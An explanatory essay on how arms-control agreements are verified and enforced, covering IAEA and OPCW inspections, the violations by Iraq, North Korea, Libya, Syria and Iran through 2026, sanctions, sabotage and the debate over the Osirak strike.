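Inspectors aim to detect whether a country has diverted one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for manufacturing losses, but they are not especially cautious, since the US government has said that 4 kg of plutonium can be enough for a bomb.

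The agency also has a timeliness goal for how soon it wants to detect a diversion. Its standard goals depend on how much work the material would still need before it could be used in a weapon.

| Material | Time to turn it into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
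| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the reasoning is that detection should take about as long as conversion. The conversion times assume that the country has already built the other parts of the bomb and tested its methods, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

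The agency's goals therefore leave other countries little or no time to choose and carry out a response before a country completes a breakout. A country that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb components about three weeks before the inspectors returned. The goals make more sense as a deterrent, since a government that expects inspectors to catch it within a month may decide not to try. Cameras that send pictures straight to the agency can also shorten the time it takes to detect a diversion.

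Another approach is to slow breakout. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. By American estimates, this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors can meet the timeliness goal much more easily in a country that has no plutonium or highly enriched uranium ready to use.

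### Failures to look

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. During the same period Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the site and elsewhere. The inspectors were right about the declared fuel, but their assignment did not include looking for anything else. American intelligence also missed the extent of the programme (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

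After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme alongside its secret enrichment programme. It planned to build one bomb from the fuel under safeguards and hoped to extract the uranium between inspections. The Gulf War ended both programmes, and in 1991 inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered the enrichment programme.

The agency arguably already had the right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites, but had never used it. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2, to check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. The measures that needed governments' consent became the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must also declare sites such as uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours'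 if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

In a country with the protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, as it first did for a country in 1999. This means that inspectors have found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or work. It does not prove that there is none, but it is a far stronger finding than the agency could make about Iraq in 1990.

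Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that, for 2024, the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities". This conclusion covers only the items that those governments have placed under safeguards, so the IAEA could reach it even though India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly does.

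The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) more formal power. Governments declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. The inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They had also confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that members had declared.

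Inspectors can reach undeclared sites through a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that any OPCW member can demand anywhere in another member's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. By October 2025 no country had requested one. OPCW (2025) records that members had repeatedly asked the inspectors to be ready, and that at their third review conference they asked for an improved standard of readiness.

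The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has not demanded a challenge inspection of either. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows where to look, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused can also take up to 108 hours to let inspectors into the site after they arrive in the country, which may be long enough to clean a laboratory. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) nevertheless argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in Syria in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. Syria might have refused to cooperate, but refusal would itself have been a clear breach.

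The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the power to send inspectors. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes run by an organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention allowed members to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. A team of them later showed that the victims had been directly downwind of the military site, but could do so only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

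### Failures to see

Inspectors can also look in the right country, or even the right building, and miss the violation. Measurement error makes this likely at large plants. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm when the measured shortfall exceeds 1.65 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time at a plant where nothing is missing. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the real loss has to be 3.3 standard errors. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. If the standard error of the yearly balance were 1% of that, or 80 kg, the loss would have to reach 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

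Large discrepancies can occur even when no one has diverted material. In 2003 Japan reported that 206 kg of plutonium was missing from the accounts of its older Tokai plant, about 3% of all the plutonium the plant had separated since 1977. Japan later recalculated the figure as 59 kg. There was no sign of diversion, but accounting alone could not have ruled it out. Inspectors therefore balance the accounts more than once a year and also rely on seals and cameras.

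Careful measurement has caught at least one serious violator. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA analyzed samples and found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted.

Inspectors in Iraq found biological weapons harder to detect. From 1991 they had the right to go almost anywhere, yet Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for four years. Coe and Vaynman attribute the programme's discovery to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in 1995 after a family dispute, but the inspectors deserve some credit too. They had noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and the month before the defection Iraq admitted making biological agents.

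The best recent evidence comes from Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that everything declared had been destroyed. But inspectors never accepted the declaration as complete. Syria amended it 20 times in response to their questions, and 19 of the 26 issues they had raised were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

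Syria's new government let OPCW inspectors in, and by March 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). That May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the OPCW suspects about 100 undeclared sites in all. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August and identified what was probably weapons-related equipment in early November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

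The treaty did not change when Assad fell, so most of the later improvement in detection must have come from Syria's cooperation. For ten years under Assad, inspectors could tell that Syria's account was incomplete, but they could not find what was missing. They were better at establishing that someone had used chemical weapons, because an attack leaves victims and contaminated soil. The OPCW's fact-finding mission covered 76 allegations and found likely or confirmed use in 20 of them, mostly of chlorine.

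### Failures to report

Governments sometimes withhold good evidence of a violation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments complained to Moscow in private but did not tell the public or the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. They did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader, or endanger other arms agreements. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

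Keeping evidence of a violation secret can also protect its source. If only ten people know about a hidden laboratory, the violator can infer from an accusation describing it that one of them has talked. Coe and Vaynman mention research on how revealing one country's cheating can weaken other countries' reasons to comply.

Governments can also stop inspectors from naming the culprit. The fact-finding mission in Syria had no authority to say who was responsible for an attack. A separate body, set up by the Security Council, blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in November 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted to let their own inspectors identify those responsible. Russia could not block that decision because it had no veto under the convention.

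### Why would an innocent country refuse inspectors?

In 1946, there was a danger that inspectors would reveal Soviet targets to American bombers. Coe and Vaynman call this kind of problem the trade-off between transparency and security, and argue that it is the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure a rival without giving it a military advantage that it would rather exploit than keep to the deal.

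In their model, country A wants country B not to arm. In each period, a secret effort by B succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$. B loses the benefits of the deal, $S$, if A detects the effort or sees the finished weapon. The weapon is worth $G$ to B, and trying to build it costs $k$. Leaving out the discount on future gains, A can offer B enough to keep the deal if

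$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G-k.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, $S=10$, $G=60$ and $k=1$, the right side is 5 and the left side is $1+9\tau$, so $\tau$ must be at least 44%. But more openness helps A plan an attack. If B can safely allow monitoring that detects up to 60% of attempts, the two countries can agree on any detection rate from 44% to 60%. If B can safely allow only 30%, they can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

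Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can admit more inspectors. This assumes that enough inspections would catch nearly all cheating, which is plausible for missile factories but much less so for a weapons programme that could fit in one laboratory.

Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. He had reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

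Another explanation is that Saddam expected sanctions to continue whatever the inspectors found, and so had little reason to help them. Both explanations could be true. Saddam also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so American suspicion had some basis.

Between the world wars, governments limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so governments could monitor the limits through spies and newspapers. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If France had seen the shortage, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

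Better inspection methods can reduce the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. They later realised that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see secret technology in American factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. They signed the treaty in 1987. Gorbachev had changed much else in Soviet policy by then, so it is hard to say how much the inspection design contributed to the agreement.

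### Which technologies can inspectors check?

Jane Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked which technologies make the problem worst. They argue that two features matter. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe divided 24 technologies into 29 cases because some changed over time.

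| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites (2 cases). Best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases). Agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material; chemical weapons (6 cases). Agreements are possible but may need intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons (5 cases). A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

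The Acheson-Lilienthal committee recognised that civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other industries, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany was considering the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but not that they would expose its other defences.

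Chemical technology fits the scheme less neatly because armies use chemical weapons for only a few purposes, while the civilian chemical industry supplies much of the economy. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, which helps explain why inspectors have strong powers but must follow careful rules about access.

Biotechnology has both problems. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and laboratories with commercial secrets are widespread. After more than six years of talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets, the two objections Vaynman and Volpe would predict. AI software probably has both problems too, although chips and data centres are easier to find and count.

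The two theories sometimes explain the same event differently. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but did limit long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the later agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe point out that the Soviet Union had started putting its military missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. Better satellites and clearer differences between the rockets probably both helped, since sharper photographs are of limited use if military missiles and space rockets look the same.

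The scheme also depends on how each case is classified. It moves biotechnology into the "dead zone" in 1953, the year scientists discovered the structure of DNA and more than twenty years before there was much of a biotechnology industry. If the date were 1980, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 would belong with nuclear material, where intrusive inspections are possible, and its lack of inspectors would need another explanation. An obvious one is that the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons and thought they had little military value.

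## What happens after a violation is found?

Even perfect inspectors can only tell governments that somebody has cheated. In *After Detection*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) complained that the debate over a nuclear test ban was nearly all about catching violators. Inspectors would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Other governments might doubt the evidence, accept an excuse because they had more important business with the violator, or believe the evidence but fear what acting on it would require.

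Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) describes Iklé's two kinds of military response. In a restorative response, the injured country returns to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by restarting its own nuclear tests. In a punitive response, it leaves the violator worse off than if the violator had never cheated, for example by starting a large military build-up.

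Restorative responses deter poorly because a violator loses nothing when others merely restore the old balance ($L$ is zero in the deterrence condition). Suppose a violator gains 10 if nobody responds, and the chance of a response is 90%. It still expects to gain 1. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response deters better, but the injured country has to pay for more weapons and risk an arms race, and the violator may doubt that the country will do so.

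Roberts adds that when a treaty has many members, many of them stand by when one breaks it. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. The evidence also tends to come from the United States, which had damaged its credibility by the time he wrote. In the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan but failed to convince many of its own friends. In 1998 it bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade critics that the plant had made anything for weapons. Roberts also suspects that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

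### Four violators and four endings

The table compares four well-known cases with Iran's, which has lasted longest and is still unresolved.

| | What others found | Who decided on the response | What they did | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, from 1991 | The Security Council, then the United States and its allies | Embargo, inspections, air strikes, invasion | 12 years | Iraq disarmed, but the United States invaded anyway |
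| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium, 1992–93 | Mainly the United States | Offered oil and reactors for a freeze | 13 years to the first test | A nuclear-armed state |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts on a ship, 2003 | Libya, the United States and Britain | Offered an end to isolation | 9 months of secret talks | Libya gave up its nuclear programme |
| Syria | A sarin attack, 2013 | The United States and Russia, then the Security Council | Threatened strikes, then removed the declared weapons | Under a year for the removal | Syria kept some weapons and used chlorine |
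| Iran | A secret enrichment plant, 2002 | The Security Council, later several governments separately | Sanctions, a deal, sabotage, strikes | 24 years so far | Wrecked plants and missing uranium |

The enforcers had the most power over Iraq because they had just defeated it in a war. The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The trade embargo imposed in August 1990 would stay until it did. Inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions over the following years.

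But the Council's members disagreed about sanctions. Russia, France and China wanted to ease the embargo as Iraq disarmed. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said in 1997 that she opposed lifting sanctions once Iraq met its obligations on weapons, which gave Iraq little reason to meet them. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed inspectors, and Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. After the invasion of 2003, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States had gone to war on bad evidence to enforce a ban that Iraq had mostly been obeying, a different failure from the one Iklé had worried about, in which governments would not believe good evidence.

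North Korea could do much more harm to the countries trying to enforce the rules against it. In early 1993 it refused to show the IAEA two suspected nuclear waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council within weeks, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first 90 days.

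The United States bargained instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. The deal didn't keep North Korea from getting the bomb, but it probably left it with a far smaller arsenal, because North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon during the freeze and never finished two larger reactors that could have produced many times as much.

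Libya approached British intelligence in March 2003 and announced in December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing had hurt the country for years, the invasion of Iraq may have frightened its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and the seizure of centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* in October made denial difficult. All three would have pushed Gaddafi towards giving up the programmes, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most. He was also giving up relatively little, because much of his centrifuge equipment was still in crates.

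Gaddafi's reward did not last. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during a civil war, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. NATO had intervened because Gaddafi was threatening his own people, but a ruler deciding whether to give up a weapons programme may not care about the reason. Libya's new government found several hundred chemical munitions that Gaddafi had never declared.

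Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Within nine months, by June 2014, the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. The Security Council had said it would impose measures if Syria broke its promises. Syrian forces later attacked with chlorine, but when the Council voted on sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

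Individual governments moved much faster than the OPCW. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after a sarin attack in April 2017. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, it struck three sites together with Britain and France. OPCW members took until April 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, a penalty recorded in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The first missile strike did not stop the chemical attacks. Large attacks became rare after the second strike, but by then the Syrian government was winning the war and had less use for them.

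### Iran, from Natanz to a naval blockade

The IAEA's Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, three and a half years after an opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz. The Council told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In 2012 the European Union added an embargo on Iranian oil. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for relief from most of these sanctions.

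The United States, one of the enforcers of that agreement, left it in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that, according to the IAEA, Iran kept to it at first and reduced its compliance as the American sanctions tightened. American officials said the deal was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional wars. Those were arguments against signing it, but by 2018 Iran had already shipped out most of its enriched uranium and could reasonably ask what it had got in return.

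The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way to restore sanctions without the risk of a veto. Any participant could complain to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Permanent members could veto that vote, but they could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. The Council's resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set this option to expire ten years after the deal's formal adoption, in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it that August, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China said that this was invalid, and the clause could not make China stop buying Iranian oil.

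On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel bombed Iran the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then suspended cooperation by law, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The resolution may have done little harm, since an agency report had already found that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

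A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, American and Iranian negotiators drafted a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 December the talks were still deadlocked and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

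*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working, but that nobody outside Iran knows what happened to the uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, by the IAEA's measure of 25 kg per bomb. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% enriched uranium survived at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had not seen any of the stockpile for 17 months.

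IAEA inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and the agency is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged plant since June 2025. Satellite pictures would probably show trucks and cranes if Iran were rebuilding Natanz, but they would not show a small new plant in a tunnel that nobody was watching.

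Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war is definitely over. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the agency's request was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This is another case of the trade-off between transparency and security, and Iran's fear is not unreasonable after two bombing campaigns. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry also blames the attacks for the alleged non-compliance itself. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came before them and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites.

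The Board's rules required it to report that finding to the Security Council. It put this off in June 2025 to give Iran more time, and again that September, according to a statement published by the UK Government (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Israel had attacked Iran one day after the finding. Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

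### Sanctions and withheld benefits

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 uses of economic sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) and judged that 34% had at least partly succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that in most of the others, force had decided the outcome, the target had not really given in, or the case was not one of economic sanctions. Iraq shows how hard it is to judge whether sanctions worked. They kept Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his weapons programmes, but he readmitted inspectors in 2002 only once an American army was gathering nearby.

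The harm to civilians is also disputed. A survey published in 1999 appeared to show that child mortality had more than doubled in most of Iraq under sanctions. Later surveys found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the figures. Ordinary Iraqis did become much poorer, while their government earned billions of dollars from smuggled oil.

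Studies of imposed sanctions leave out the threats that worked, because a government that gives in early is never sanctioned. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that this hides much of the effect of sanctions on nuclear programmes. Governments that depend on the United States mostly decide not to start a programme, so the ones that are sanctioned are those least likely to mind. This fits Iklé's expectation, as Roberts reports it, that sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. Roberts also cites Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator in 1994, who said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decision to bargain. The Security Council had not yet imposed any over North Korea's nuclear programme, so the threat of sanctions must have accounted for much of that effect.

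Withholding a benefit is often easier than imposing a penalty, because the enforcer only has to stop giving something. In the mid-1970s South Korea was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb and planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States threatened to block financing for South Korea's power reactors and hinted that the alliance between the two countries could suffer. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Few countries depend so heavily on one protector, and the same threat would have been useless against North Korea, which had no alliance with the United States.

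Sanctions or withheld benefits can change a government's behaviour only if it believes that giving in will end the pressure. If a programme is worth 20 to a government and sanctions take away 50, it gains 30 by giving up the programme, provided the sanctions then stop. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that they will, the expected relief is 15, and it does better to keep the programme. Doubling the sanctions would raise the expected relief to 30, but so would convincing the government that the chance of relief was 60%. Albright's remark about Iraq and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal both made relief seem less likely to anyone who bargained with the United States afterwards.

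### Interdiction and sabotage

A government can slow a programme by seizing its supplies, especially when the parts are specialised and few companies make them. But it can misunderstand what it has seized. In 2001 American intelligence had a shipment of aluminium tubes bound for Iraq intercepted in Jordan. The CIA judged that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The experts were right, but the tubes became one of the main pieces of evidence used to justify invading Iraq.

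Broader blockades need many governments to keep cooperating for years. After North Korea's nuclear tests, the Security Council restricted its trade, and a panel of experts reported on ships that broke the rules. Russia, which by then was buying North Korean ammunition, ended the panel's work with a veto in March 2024. The American blockade of Iran in 2026 requires no vote, but the US Navy has to stay in the area and the United States has to accept the effects on the oil market.

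Sabotage can set a programme back without an open attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally thought to have been built by the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran may have lost about a year and some confidence in its engineers, but outsiders have no good way to measure either.

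Sabotage can also provoke the violator. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. It might have done so anyway to gain leverage in the nuclear talks, but the explosion gave it a reason to act at once. That decision led to the 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium that inspectors cannot find.

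### The argument over Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's secret programme had got, and many people decided that Israel had been right. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making the war easier.

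The case for the attack is that a large reactor can make plutonium, and Iraq had little other obvious use for this one. Iraq had first tried to buy a French reactor better suited to making plutonium for bombs. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam was already talking in the late 1970s about how a bomb would help him fight Israel. If he meant to build one anyway, the attack took away his most advanced means of doing so, and Iraq never replaced the reactor.

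By contrast, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from the programme, concluded in 2011 that the attack on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Osirak was poorly suited to making weapons material, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. Before the attack, Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting towards a weapons option without a clear order, a proper organisation or much money. Afterwards, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run a secret enrichment programme, and put far more people and money into it.

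These findings can be reconciled. Saddam could have wanted a bomb for years without organising anyone to build it, and the attack could have led him to start a programme. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence on what Iraqi scientists were doing seems stronger than an inference from what Saddam said he wanted. But nobody can know whether he would have ordered them to build a bomb in 1983 or 1985 without the attack, especially since he was fighting a long war with Iran.

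Whether an attack like the one on Iraq's Osirak reactor counts as a success depends on when one judges it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the attack Iraq had a 30% chance of starting a serious programme, which would have taken seven years to produce a bomb. Suppose the attack raised that chance to 90% but forced Iraq onto a harder route that took twelve years. After ten years, the chance of an Iraqi bomb is 30% without the attack and zero with it. After fifteen years, it is 30% without the attack and 90% with it. The Gulf War interrupted Iraq's secret programme after almost exactly ten years, for reasons unrelated to the attack. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, people might now remember the attack as a mistake that led to an Iraqi bomb.

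Israel's attack on a secret Syrian reactor in September 2007 went better. North Korea had helped to build it, Syria could hardly have replaced it alone, and no one has found evidence that Syria tried. Iran's case is closer to Iraq's, because Iran has thousands of trained people and can make its own centrifuges. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 gained time by wrecking the known plants, but they also ended inspections at the sites holding the uranium and gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent.

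### How much can a handful of cases show?

Counting Iraq and Libya as successes and the other three cases as failures gives a success rate of 40%, but even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 85%. Reasonable people could also count anywhere from one to four successes, depending on whether they think eight years of frozen reactors or the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals should count as success.

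The famous cases are far from a random sample. People remember them because they dragged on or ended in war, while South Korea's cancelled purchase is known mainly to specialists. A government that quietly fixes its accounts after a private warning may leave no public record. The famous cases therefore probably make enforcement look worse than it is, although the omission of programmes that nobody discovered would have the opposite effect.

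The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* applies the same questions to four cases, from the Versailles limits on Germany to North Korea. This helps readers notice what a compelling account of a case leaves out. But the cases still differ, so the same response would have meant something different in each. Syria used its chemical weapons, Libya had barely begun to build a nuclear weapon, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul.

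Some findings hold across these different cases. Disagreement in the Security Council delayed or weakened the response to every violator except Libya, whose disarmament did not depend on the Council. Bargains also produced measurable results as long as both sides kept them, including in North Korea, where nobody had won a war first. It is much less clear that harsher pressure would have worked better, because enforcers mostly tried it on governments that had already resisted milder pressure.

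### When the violator is a great power

No outside body could have forced the United States or Russia to keep an arms-control treaty, because both had nuclear weapons and vetoes on the UN Security Council. Each kept to the limits because it wanted the other to do the same.

A country can get a serious violation reversed without leaving the treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet Union said for years that it was for tracking satellites. The United States kept to the treaty but refused to conclude a new agreement on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power during the dispute, wanted the new agreement more than the radar, and in 1989 his government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

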